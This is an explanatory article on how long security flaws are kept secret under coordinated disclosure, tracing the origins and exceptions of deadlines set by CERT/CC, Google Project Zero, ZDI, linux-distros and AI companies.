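# How long to keep a security flaw secret: disclosure deadlines, patches, and dangerous AI capabilities that have no patch

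## What is a disclosure embargo, and what is it waiting for?

A disclosure embargo is a period in which the people who know about a security flaw in a product keep the details private. The flaw, or vulnerability, lets an attacker break the product's security, for instance to read files or take over a machine. Whoever discovers one usually tells the product's maker first and publishes the details only after a set time, often 45 or 90 days. People in computer security have argued about this custom for decades, mainly because keeping a flaw secret from attackers means the people they might attack don't know about it either.

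The finder is the person or team that discovers the flaw and reports it. The vendor is the company or open-source project responsible for fixing the product, ideally with a patch, a change that removes the flaw. If no patch exists, there may still be a mitigation, such as switching off the affected feature, that reduces the danger without removing the flaw. Users have to install the patch or apply the mitigation. Sometimes a coordinator passes reports between finders and vendors and may publish them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988.

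CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines an embargo as an informal agreement not to publish information about a vulnerability until some future time. There is no contract, and anyone may leave at any time. The usual penalty for leaving is that the others hesitate to include that person in the next case. Under the principles, an embargo needs an exact end date, should last between a few days and a few months, and must never be extended repeatedly until it becomes indefinite. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, typically asks for less than 30 days. When the embargo ends, the parties may publish but don't have to.

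A finder can also set the embargo period without an agreement. The report then includes a disclosure deadline, the date on which the finder will publish the details.

### Three policies

The simplest policy is permanent secrecy. Some finders tell nobody, hoping that attackers will not discover the flaw independently. Others tell the vendor and let it decide whether to publish. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that most bug bounty programmes, in which vendors pay for reports, still require finders to leave publication to the vendor. Vendors have reasons to prefer silence, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad press. It is hard to know how often attackers fail to find these flaws because, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, flaws that stay hidden leave little data.

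Under the opposite policy, full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, typically with code that demonstrates the attack, and may give the vendor no warning. Its defenders argue that users deserve to know what is wrong with the products they depend on, that they can then protect themselves or demand action, and that other researchers can check the claim. But attackers learn the details at the same time, before anyone has a patch.

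Coordinated disclosure with a time limit is the compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor works on a patch, and the details are published once the patch is available or the deadline has passed.

Announcing that a flaw exists while withholding the details can be another workable compromise if the notice contains enough information for users to protect themselves. A hint without that information is riskier than it seems because, in CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows that a particular feature of a product has a flaw knows enough to find it.

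### One bug, six events

In an invented case, a finder notices that a program clinics use to back up their records lets anyone download any file by typing a certain string into the login box. On day 0 she reports the flaw to the vendor and says she will publish it on day 90. The vendor's engineers reproduce the problem in the second week. Their first repair breaks an older version of the program, and they do not have a working patch until day 63. On day 70 they release it with a notice urging clinics to update, and the last clinic installs it on day 88. On day 90 the finder publishes her account, including a few lines of code that carry out the attack. Criminals start trying the attack a week later, but it fails because every clinic has installed the patch.

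Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, developed a model that reduces such a story to the order of six events. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* gives the definitions:

- Vendor aware (V): the vendor knows of the flaw, however it found out. Day 0 here.
- Fix ready (F): a working patch exists, whether or not anyone outside the vendor has it. Day 63.
- Public aware (P): the existence of the flaw is public knowledge. Day 70.
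- Fix deployed (D): users have the patch installed. Day 88.
- Exploit public (X): anyone can reproduce the attack from published information. Day 90.
- Attacks observed (A): there is evidence of active exploitation, meaning use of the flaw in real attacks. Day 97.

The last two are separate because attackers often keep their methods secret, so investigators may find evidence of a break-in even when nobody has published a way to repeat it.

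The order also depends on who installs the patch. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers, as with webmail, can patch it before telling anyone, so D can come before P. The clinics run their own copies, so they had to hear about the patch before they could install it.

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) reduces these to 70. A vendor must know of a flaw before it can have a patch, and must have the patch before anyone can install it. CERT/CC also assumes that the vendor learns of a flaw before the public does or immediately afterward, and that publishing an exploit immediately makes the public aware of the flaw.

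CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out twelve preferences about the order of events. V (the vendor learns of the flaw), F (a fix is ready) and D (the fix is deployed) should each come before P (the public learns of the flaw), X (an exploit is public) and A (attacks begin), which makes nine. The next two are that the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit is public and before attacks begin. The twelfth is that a public exploit should come before attacks, because attackers have a bigger advantage when they use a method that defenders have not yet seen. CERT/CC is not recommending that anyone publish exploits.

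The table gives the number of preferences met in several versions of the clinic story.

| What happens | Order | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor hosts the program and patches it before anyone else hears | V, F, D, P, X, A | 12 |
| The story as told above | V, F, P, D, X, A | 11 |
| The deadline passes with no patch; the finder publishes; the patch still reaches users before an exploit appears | V, P, F, D, X, A | 10 |
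| The deadline passes with no patch; the finder publishes; an exploit and attacks follow before the patch | V, P, X, A, F, D | 6 |
| The finder publishes an exploit on the first day and attackers beat the vendor | X, P, V, A, F, D | 3 |
| The vendor knows and does nothing, the finder stays silent, and attackers discover the flaw | V, A, X, P, F, D | 3 |
| Attackers have the flaw before anyone else | A, X, P, V, F, D | 0 |

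These counts are rough because the model records only the order of events, not the time between them or the number of attacks. A patch that users install an hour before the first attack scores the same as one they install six months before. The case in which the finder publishes at the deadline and attackers win anyway (6) scores higher than the case in which she stays silent and attackers find the flaw themselves (3), because users at least had a warning. But her publication may have brought the attacks on sooner or led to more of them, and the order of events can't show whether the warning was worth that.

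The model is more useful for showing how hard it is to get events to happen in a good order. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each order would occur by chance, if every event that could come next were equally likely at each step. The vendor would learn of the flaw before attacks began 75% of the time. Users would have the patch before attacks began about 19% of the time, and before the public heard of the flaw only 3.7% of the time, so those two outcomes usually take deliberate effort.

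In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to 63 flaws that they saw attackers try to exploit between March 2021 and March 2023. Coordinated disclosure did better than luck, though less well than earlier work had found for Microsoft's products alone. The sample is small and contains only flaws that somebody tried to exploit, so the result may not hold for other flaws.

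### What secrecy has to buy

An embargo leaves the flaw in place. In the invented case, every clinic is as exposed on day 40 as on day 0. The clinics don't know to take the login page offline or watch for odd file requests, because nobody has told them about the flaw.

Meanwhile, the flaw may not stay secret. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* lists the causes: other people can find the same flaw and not all of them will report it, cooperative parties sometimes leak, and attackers do their own research. The risk grows with the number of people who know and the length of the wait.

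The vendor's work on a fix justifies the embargo. Secrecy delays public disclosure, public exploits and attacks (P, X and A) while the vendor prepares the fix and the clinics install it (F and D). If the engineers never start, the clinics are as vulnerable on day 90 as they were on day 0, and attackers have had another three months to look for the flaw.

Postponing disclosure indefinitely can work without a patch if the clinics replace the program with a different one before any attacker finds the flaw. For an obscure flaw in a dying product, that may even be a good bet. But secrecy works in this case because the replacement ends the exposure. Without a replacement, the clinics would have to stay lucky for as long as they kept the program.

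CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* bars anyone from proposing a new embargo once the flaw is public, an exploit is public or there is evidence of attacks. By then there is little left to keep secret. With a few exceptions, people also should not propose one after users have the patch. If the patch is ready but not yet installed, a new embargo should be brief and used only to prepare to publish or install it.

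The parties are waiting for D, when the clinics have installed the patch, and not only for its release. In the invented case, the last clinic installs the patch 18 days after it is released. Those 18 days are dangerous because the patch can reveal the flaw. The security blogger Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, points out that both researchers and criminals take patches apart to see what they repair, so even a patch that a vendor releases without comment may give the flaw away. Once the patch is out, the clinics are therefore in a race to install it before criminals can work out the flaw and exploit it.

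### Why a finder may set the date alone

An embargo gives the vendor time to finish its patch, but if it ends only when the patch is ready, the vendor decides how long its own customers stay uninformed. The vendor also has reasons to delay, since patches cost money and a secret flaw doesn't embarrass it. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the turn to full disclosure partly to finders who had grown tired of vendors that ignored their reports or tried to hide them.

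By setting a date in advance, the finder takes that decision away from the vendor. She can do this because she holds the information. Under CERT/CC's rules, she may withhold the report until the vendor accepts an embargo, and she may publish at once if the vendor rejects her terms or never answers. The sensible response for the vendor is to accept the date and then ask for more time, since a short embargo is usually better than none, according to CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model*. CERT/CC normally counts its own deadline from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot delay the deadline by failing to reply.

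A fixed date puts pressure on the vendor, which knows that its customers will hear about the flaw on day 90 and would rather have a patch to offer them. It also limits how long users go without knowing about the flaw. Once they know, they may be able to do something about it even without a patch. In 2004, for example, CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser of the day by advising people to use a different one. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, recall that this advice was controversial at the time, and ask how people would react to being advised to drive a different car.

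CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that telling the public about a problem without telling them what to do about it can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. When no patch exists by the deadline, the finder may well do more good in that single case by waiting another month. But finders deal with vendors repeatedly, and if a finder always waits another month, vendors don't need to take her deadline seriously. A finder who publishes on the deadline without a patch accepts some risk to the users of this product in the hope of faster patches for everyone later. Whether vendors do move faster is an empirical question.

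Both purposes depend on somebody being able to act. Pressure is useful if the vendor can produce a patch, and a warning is useful if users can install one, apply a mitigation or stop using the product. That is a safe assumption for most software, but less so for the connected devices that Householder and colleagues describe, some of which the vendor could repair only by replacing them. It may fail altogether when the finding is a hazardous capability of an AI model, such as an ability to give real help with a biological weapon, because nobody can ship a patch for it. If the protective event cannot happen, it is unclear what purpose a fixed date serves.

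## Where did 45 days, 90 days and the other periods come from?

The organisations that set disclosure deadlines have explained why a deadline should exist in much more detail than why it should be 45 or 90 days. Most of them wanted a deadline because, without one, vendors took too long to fix flaws or never fixed them. They usually chose the length by judging how quickly vendors could produce a fix and how long finders would be willing to wait.

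### CERT/CC's 45 days

Before October 2000, CERT/CC did not publish flaws that had no patch, as Luening reported in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (2000). CERT/CC had lost some trust because of this. In Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*, Russ Cooper of the Internet Computer Security Association describes a constant belief that CERT/CC knew of flaws and told only the vendor.

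On 3 October 2000, Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability handling team, posted *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to Bugtraq, a mailing list for open discussion of flaws. Hernan wrote that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the initial report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". It might publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as active exploitation or a repair that required changing an established standard. The stated goal was to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time.

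CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* partly explains the 45-day period in its answers to common questions. CERT/CC says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation, and that a shorter period, such as 30 or 15 days, wouldn't realistically help. It doesn't stay quiet until a fix exists because finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. These are reasons not to go much below 45 days and not to wait forever, but they don't favour 45 days over other periods that would also strike a balance, such as 40 or 60. CERT/CC cites no figures on how long repairs took or how soon attacks came.

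CERT/CC's policy promised to credit finders by name. According to Government Technology, this was meant to satisfy people who wanted recognition and persuade them to give the vendor a chance first. CERT/CC also withheld exploits because it thought they harmed far more people than they helped. Cory Cohen of CERT/CC told Luening that the policy was a "middle-of-the-road decision".

Allan Paller, research director of the Systems Administration, Networking and Security Institute, objected that attackers don't need 45 days. That is true of attackers who already know of the flaw, and a 45-day silence does nothing to protect users from them. But CERT/CC had put no limit on the wait before, so by Paller's reasoning the new rule was an improvement. Vendors that wanted silence until they had a patch made the opposite complaint, that publishing earlier would give attackers information.

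Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, called the policy a step in the right direction. He doubted that a description alone would get vendors to act, because many dismiss a flaw as theoretical until someone writes an exploit. He also pointed out that three of CERT/CC's previous four advisories had referred readers to his company, SecurityFocus, which did publish exploits.

CERT/CC still uses 45 days, and the opening of its current policy is almost word for word what Hernan posted in 2000.

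### Five days to answer, 30 to repair

Individual people who found flaws were also setting their own disclosure terms. RFPolicy, published in 2000 by a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy, gave a vendor five working days to reply to a report. A vendor that kept in touch could have more time to fix the flaw.

Two attempts at a common rule followed. In 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a draft called *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The task force did not adopt it. The following year the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software vendors and security companies, published guidelines. Both documents used 30 days as the starting point for how long a repair should take. Under the guidelines, the vendor and the finder would agree on the actual date.

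Organisations borrowed from each other rather than settling on a single standard. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, says its policy was inspired by those of CERT/CC, Facebook, Google, Rain Forest Puppy and the Zero Day Initiative.

### Google's 60 days and the Zero Day Initiative's six months

In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) from Google's security team complained that vendors increasingly used the principle of "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years. Attackers often found the same flaws in the meantime. The team proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Google would let its researchers set deadlines according to how hard a flaw was to fix, and choose a short one if attackers already seemed to know about it.

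That September the team added a note explaining how it had chosen the number. It accepted that vendors could not fix every flaw in 60 days, and denied that publication was a punishment. The team had asked how long users should stay exposed to a critical flaw before they would be better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for example by disabling a service or restricting access to it.

CERT/CC had justified 45 days by what a large vendor could manage. Google's team started from the users instead. Calculating a deadline that way requires knowing how fast the danger grows while the flaw is kept secret and how many users would act on a warning. The team estimated neither, so its 60 days was still a judgement.

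Two weeks after Google's proposal, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) set its own deadline of six months. ZDI, now part of the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Until then it had waited for a patch, however long that took. By August 2010, 31 of its high-risk flaws had been waiting for a patch for more than a year, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010), and some of its reports were three years old. Aaron Portnoy of ZDI said that vendors took longer than they needed because they faced no consequences for it, while his own staff had the extra work.

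Rapid7, another security company, had recently adopted a limit of 15 days, after which it passed the report to CERT/CC, whose 45-day rule then applied, for a total of 60 days. Rapid7's chief security officer, HD Moore, told Dark Reading that 60 days was long enough to tell whether a vendor was going to make a fix a priority, a reason that doesn't depend on how long the fix takes.

Microsoft rejected any fixed deadline. Mike Reavey, who directed its security response centre, argued that some flaws take longer to fix than others and that Microsoft had to test its patches heavily before release. He was right that no single deadline suits every flaw. But when ZDI let vendors set their own schedules, some of the flaws it reported were still unpatched three years later.

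A vendor that summer could therefore have 60 days to fix a serious flaw if Google reported it and six months if ZDI did. The two rules did not cover quite the same flaws, since Google's applied only to critical ones, but ZDI's backlog also included many high-risk flaws. The gap seems to reflect how long Google and ZDI were willing to wait more than any difference in the software.

ZDI later cut its deadline from six months to 120 days. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, attributes the cut to data that ZDI had tracked on disclosures and patch releases. This is the clearest case of an organisation setting its period from records, although the announcement does not include the data. Records of this kind show how quickly vendors deliver patches, so ZDI can use them to judge how short a deadline vendors are able to meet, but not how soon attackers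 are likely to find the flaw.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, started in 2014 with a deadline of 90 days. Google as a whole moved from 60 days to 90 in February 2015, according to a later note on the post by Evans and colleagues, so the most widely copied deadline in the field was longer than the one it replaced. The note gives no reason for the change. One reason may be that the 60-day deadline had applied only to critical flaws and could be adjusted, while Project Zero applied one deadline to nearly everything it reported and so had to allow time for the harder repairs.

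Project Zero (2019) explained why it wanted a deadline. Google's researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date for more than a decade, on the theory that publishing before a fix needlessly exposes users. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The researchers had hoped that vendors would get better at sorting reports and at developing, testing and releasing patches, but did not see this happen.

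The researchers also could not count on the flaws staying secret in the meantime. Project Zero said that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws that defensive researchers reported. It could not say how often this happened, but said it was regular enough to affect policy.

All this is a good argument against letting the vendor choose the date, but a weaker one for setting the deadline at 90 days. The account is Project Zero's own and gives no count of late fixes, and fixes that took over six months would support a deadline of 60 or 120 days equally well. Project Zero says that it tried to choose periods that were "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable". CERT/CC defended its 45-day period in similar terms, though it is half as long.

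Other organisations then treated 90 days as a given. Anthropic uses its Claude AI models to find flaws in other people's software. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026, adopts what it calls the "industry standard 90-day disclosure deadline".

### Why Linux gets by with 14 days

Most users get the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, through distributions, which are complete systems that companies and volunteer projects assemble and maintain. The distributions' security staff share a private mailing list, linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days for the list, with fewer than seven preferred.

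For kernel flaws, the 14-day limit starts at a different point from the 90-day one. A finder must first tell the kernel security team and wait for the fix, and only then tell linux-distros, so the 14 days are for preparing and releasing a fix that already exists. The kernel security team sometimes holds back a finished fix for a limited number of days, counted from when the fix is available. Neither limit covers the time spent writing the fix, so a kernel flaw could in principle stay private for longer than CERT/CC's 45 days without anyone breaking a rule.

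Most embargoes on the list end before the time limit. Openwall recorded 44 reports from January to July 2025, with a median embargo of seven days and a maximum of 20.

The list applies its 14-day limit even when no patch exists, so it suits some flaws badly. Solar Designer, who has long run the list, acknowledged in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that 14 days might not be enough to prepare a fix, especially for flaws in processor design. Those also affect other operating systems, whose makers may be used to much longer periods. He said almost no such flaws had come to the list, which he attributed to a lot of luck.

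### How far anyone calculated these periods

Practical concerns can affect the length of a deadline. Under a strict 14-day limit on the linux-distros mailing list, a flaw reported on a Thursday or Friday would become public just before a weekend. In January 2012, after list members proposed a change, Openwall (2012) allowed up to 19 days in such cases so that publication could move to a Monday or, preferably, a Tuesday. The current limit is again 14 days, without this exception.

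The Dutch government also based its guidance on existing practice. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) consulted organisations that had started to publish disclosure policies and summarised their practice in guidelines in January 2013. Virus Bulletin's *Dutch disclosure guidelines* (2013) reported that these suggested 60 days for software and six months for hardware, which tends to take longer to fix. The revised guideline, NCSC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), keeps both periods. It describes 60 days as a commonly used period and allows the finder and the organisation to agree on a longer or shorter one, depending on how many systems are at risk and how hard the repair is.

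The Dutch guideline allows about three times as long for a hardware flaw as for a software flaw, because hardware can be much harder to fix. Project Zero applied the same deadline to both. It accepted that hardware vendors faced real obstacles, but thought its policy was pushing them to invest in faster repairs. Which approach is better depends on whether hardware vendors are slow because the work is hard or because nobody has pressed them.

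The round numbers are also some evidence that all these periods are conventions. The deadlines are 45, 60, 90, 120 and 180 days, and the short embargo is exactly two weeks. Periods calculated from data on repairs and attacks would be unlikely to come out in whole or half months every time. Even ZDI, which had records to work from, chose whole months when it moved from six months to four.

When Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, it said the older, conventional ones had assumed that fixes move "at human speed" and that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the passage. By this account, a 90-day window made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months.

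Anthropic's suggestion that rediscovery was rare doesn't quite fit the record. Google's team in 2010 and Project Zero later both defended deadlines by arguing that attackers were finding the same flaws, and the researchers who spoke to Dark Reading in 2010 said this was happening more and more. If rediscovery had been as rare as Anthropic suggests, there would have been less need for a deadline. But if it had usually taken a few days, nobody could have defended a wait of three months. The people who chose 90 days must have believed something in between, but they did not calculate the 90 days from a rate of rediscovery.

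OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the company's disclosure timelines "open-ended by default". OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might need closer work with the maintainers and more time to repair properly. That is a coherent reason not to set a date in advance. But the policy also brings back the arrangement that Google and ZDI had given up, in which the vendor has no deadline, and OpenAI does not explain why vendors would now behave better.

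### The periods in December 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates reports about products such as industrial control systems and medical devices, uses CERT/CC's 45-day period more narrowly. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to contact a vendor if the vendor doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable date for a repair. It has no fixed period for cooperative vendors. An older CISA page, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, lists exceptions in nearly the same words that CERT/CC used in 2000, which suggests that CISA took over the number along with the text.

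VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives vendors 120 days. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, says the aim is to give the vendor a reasonable amount of time, but does not explain why that should be 120 days.

The table leaves out special rules for flaws under attack, grace periods and the extra time some bodies allow for installing a patch.

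| Body | Basic period | Counted from | Reason given for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First attempt to contact the vendor | Already hard for a large organisation; a shorter period wouldn't help |
| CISA | None with a cooperative vendor; otherwise as early as day 45 | First attempt to contact the vendor | None |
| Project Zero | 90 days | Report to the vendor | Ambitious but achievable |
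| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | First notification of the vendor | Its own data on disclosures and patches |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Contact with the vendor | A "reasonable amount of time" |
| linux-distros | At most 14 days, preferably under 7 | First message to the list | None for the figure; reporters should preferably have a fix ready |
| Linux kernel security team | None until a fix exists, then a limited delay | Availability of the fix | None for the figure; the team concentrates on getting flaws fixed |
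| OpenAI | Open-ended | No clock | Complex flaws may need more time |
| Anthropic | 90 days | Report to the vendor | Industry standard |
| Dutch NCSC guidance | About 60 days for software, 6 months for hardware | Set by agreement | Common practice; hardware is harder to fix |

Two of these entries will soon be out of date. Project Zero's deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 days otherwise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

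The policies also differ on what is published and when. Project Zero publishes the technical details after 90 days. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* provides for only a limited advisory after 120 days, with advice on how users can protect themselves. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but may publish without it in cases such as active exploitation or a vendor's failure to act with appropriate diligence.

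ZDI and VulnCheck, which have the longest fixed deadlines for software in the table, may both help some customers defend themselves before a patch exists. ZDI may send protective filters to Trend Micro's customers on the day it notifies the vendor, and VulnCheck may give its customers details of the flaw. A long embargo can therefore be less dangerous for these customers than for everyone else who uses the product, though neither company gives this as a reason for waiting 120 days.

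## When is a deadline extended or shortened, and what happens if no patch arrives?

On 29 December 2014, Google's Project Zero published details of a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not patched within 90 days. It published details of two more flaws over the following weeks, both just before Microsoft released a patch, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Updates Controversial Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Microsoft had asked Google to wait until Tuesday 13 January 2015, when a patch was due in its regular monthly release, but Google published on Sunday 11 January, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*.

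Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that this felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that most customers do nothing when they hear of a flaw, because they rely on the vendor's update. He also said that attackers exploited almost no privately reported flaws before a fix was out, but did so far more often when the details became public first.

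Betz gave no figures, and his comparison can't show how much of the difference publication caused. Flaws that become public early may differ from the rest in other ways, and nobody can count undetected attacks. His complaint about the two days is harder to answer. A deadline is supposed to make a vendor produce a patch, and Microsoft already had a release date for this one. Customers also couldn't do much with two days' warning. The best argument for publishing anyway is that a vendor that gets two extra days once may expect them every time.

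The two companies' policies were closer than their dispute made them seem. Microsoft could also publish advice about another company's unpatched flaw if the details were already public, if attackers were using the flaw, or if the vendor didn't respond. The companies disagreed about what to do when a vendor cooperated but was late with its patch.

### The 14-day grace period

In February 2015, Google changed its rules so that a deadline falling on a weekend or US public holiday would move to the next working day (Google, 2015). That change alone would have moved the January publication to Monday, still a day before Microsoft's patch.

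The more important change was a grace period of 14 days. To get it, a vendor had to tell Google before day 90 that it would release a patch on a specific day in the two weeks after the deadline. Google would then hold the details until the patch was available. If a vendor expected to need 20 more days, it got no extension and Google published on day 90.

The grace period was for vendors that had nearly finished, so the vendor that needed the most time got no extension. A vendor with a release date can tell the finder exactly what the extra days are for, whereas extra time without a date is the kind of open-ended wait that Google had given up.

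By July 2025, vendors had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Project Zero had reported since the grace period was introduced (238 of 1,927) during those 14 extra days. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists twelve Windows flaws, and Microsoft fixed seven of them between day 92 and day 103. Some of that is probably due to Microsoft's monthly schedule, which was the original reason for the grace period. Some vendors may also have come to plan for 104 days rather than 90, and the fix dates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

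### Extra time to install the patch

Until 2020, Project Zero usually published a flaw's details on day 90 or once the vendor had fixed it, whichever came first, though researchers had some discretion. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20, the details could be published while most of its customers were still running the old version.

Project Zero tried a different rule, "Full 90", for flaws reported from 1 January 2020. It published the details on day 90, regardless of whether the vendor had fixed the flaw on day 20 or day 89. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that users become safer when they install a patch, and that a vendor who finished sooner would now give them more time to install it before publication. He also hoped that vendors would use the full period to look for the underlying cause of a flaw. He said too many had been "papering over the cracks", which let attackers revive an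 old exploit with small changes.

The trial also spared Project Zero some arguments with vendors, who had complained that they couldn't predict when its researchers would consider a flaw fixed. Under Full 90, that judgment no longer affected the publication date.

After a year of this incentive, Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long vendors took to develop patches. Vendors still worried that Project Zero would publish the details before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore added a 30-day adoption window for users to install the patch. Under this *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it did, the details stayed private for 30 days after the release.

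The table applies both rules to four flaws, assuming that the vendor doesn't agree to earlier publication.

| When the vendor releases a patch | Published under Full 90 (2020) | Days to install | Published under 90+30 (2021 to 2026) | Days to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 90 | 50 | Day 70 | 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 90 | 5 | Day 115 | 30 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 100 | 0 | Day 120 at the latest | 20 |
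| Never | Day 90 | None | Day 90 | None |

The 90+30 rule gives users 20 fewer days than the trial did to install the patch for the flaw fixed on day 40, and 25 more days for the flaw fixed on day 85. Both rules give users the same amount of time when a patch is released on day 60, so the change favoured vendors that took more than 60 days.

The flaw fixed on day 100 shows how the two extensions overlap. Each day the vendor uses of the 14-day grace period shortens the 30-day adoption window by a day. A vendor that releases its patch on day 104, the last day allowed, leaves its users 16 days to install it before publication. Under the 2020 trial they would have had none, because Project Zero published such a flaw on the day the patch came out.

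Under 90+30, Project Zero publishes a flaw on day 90 if it has no patch and no date for one, but waits until day 115 if the flaw was patched on day 85. Publishing the unpatched flaw seems more dangerous, but the extra time after a patch lets users install it. Without a patch or a date for one, nobody knows whether waiting another 25 days would bring one.

The adoption window makes sense only if secrecy still has some value once a patch is out. Project Zero accepted that this value was limited, since a patch can reveal the flaw to skilled attackers. Waiting mainly kept the details from less skilled attackers, who might otherwise copy them. Willis acknowledged that the new rule would also keep details from defenders, making it harder for them to test a patch, look for related flaws or write software that detects attacks.

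Phone owners can also have much less than 30 days to install a fix. Samsung fixed one flaw in its image-processing software on 7 October 2025, but the first phone known to Project Zero to get the fix received it on 28 October. Project Zero counts the 30 days from when it marks a flaw as fixed, so if it did that on 7 October, owners had at most nine days to install the fix before publication.

Willis expected to reduce the 90- and 30-day periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, partly because deadlines set in multiples of seven days are less likely to fall on a weekend. But the periods stayed the same until 13 November 2026, when Project Zero dropped the adoption window and the grace period, as Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026).

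### Seven days when attackers already have the flaw

Google allows seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using a flaw. It introduced this limit in May 2013, arguing that attackers break into more computers every day that such a flaw stays secret and unpatched (The Hacker News, 2013).

Google says that seven days may be too short for some vendors to patch a flaw that is under attack, but should be long enough for them to publish advice on mitigations, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. If the vendor has released neither a patch nor an advisory by then, Google supports researchers who publish the details.

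Project Zero applied a stricter version, publishing on day 7 unless the vendor had released a patch. From 2021 a vendor could ask for three more days, and the 30-day adoption window also applied. If the vendor released a patch on day 5, Project Zero published on day 35. If the vendor used the three-day grace period, Project Zero published on day 37.

A week of secrecy can still help when attackers already know the flaw, because often only one group knows it and publication would give it to all the others. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* also treats public flaws differently from flaws known to some attackers. An embargo must end immediately if the flaw becomes public, should end if there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw or have a working exploit, and may end if there is evidence that they know the technical details.

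### Ten exceptions in 2,103 cases

Google also reserves the right to extend or shorten a deadline in "extreme circumstances". By July 2025, it had extended Project Zero's deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases, not counting grace periods.

| Case | Usual limit | Length recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "task_t considered harmful" (2016) | 90 days | 145 days |
| Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws | 90 days | 216 days |
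| One flaw that attackers were using against Windows (2020) | 7 days | 23 days |
| Three flaws in attacks discovered in October 2020 | 7 days | 98, 98 and 101 days |
| Four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems that allowed attacks over the internet (2023) | 90 days | 136, 136, 136 and 174 days |

Project Zero doesn't say whether these day counts start from the original report. Users may have had patches for the October 2020 flaws before the three months ended. Under that year's rule, Project Zero would have published after seven days even if the vendor had already released a patch, so an extension may have given users time to install one.

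Willis wrote in 2020 that there had been only two exceptions in five years. The other eight came later. Four of the ten involved flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which had the shortest deadline. Ten cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that Google sometimes thought publishing on the usual date would be worse than making an exception, even though it wanted vendors to believe the date was firm.

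### How CERT/CC adjusts its 45 days

CERT/CC leaves itself more discretion. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets "extenuating circumstances" change the 45-day deadline. These include active exploitation, changes to a standard, especially serious threats, which will probably shorten the deadline, and repairs to core operating system components, which will lengthen it. Such an extension has no fixed maximum, and CERT/CC can negotiate another date with the vendor.

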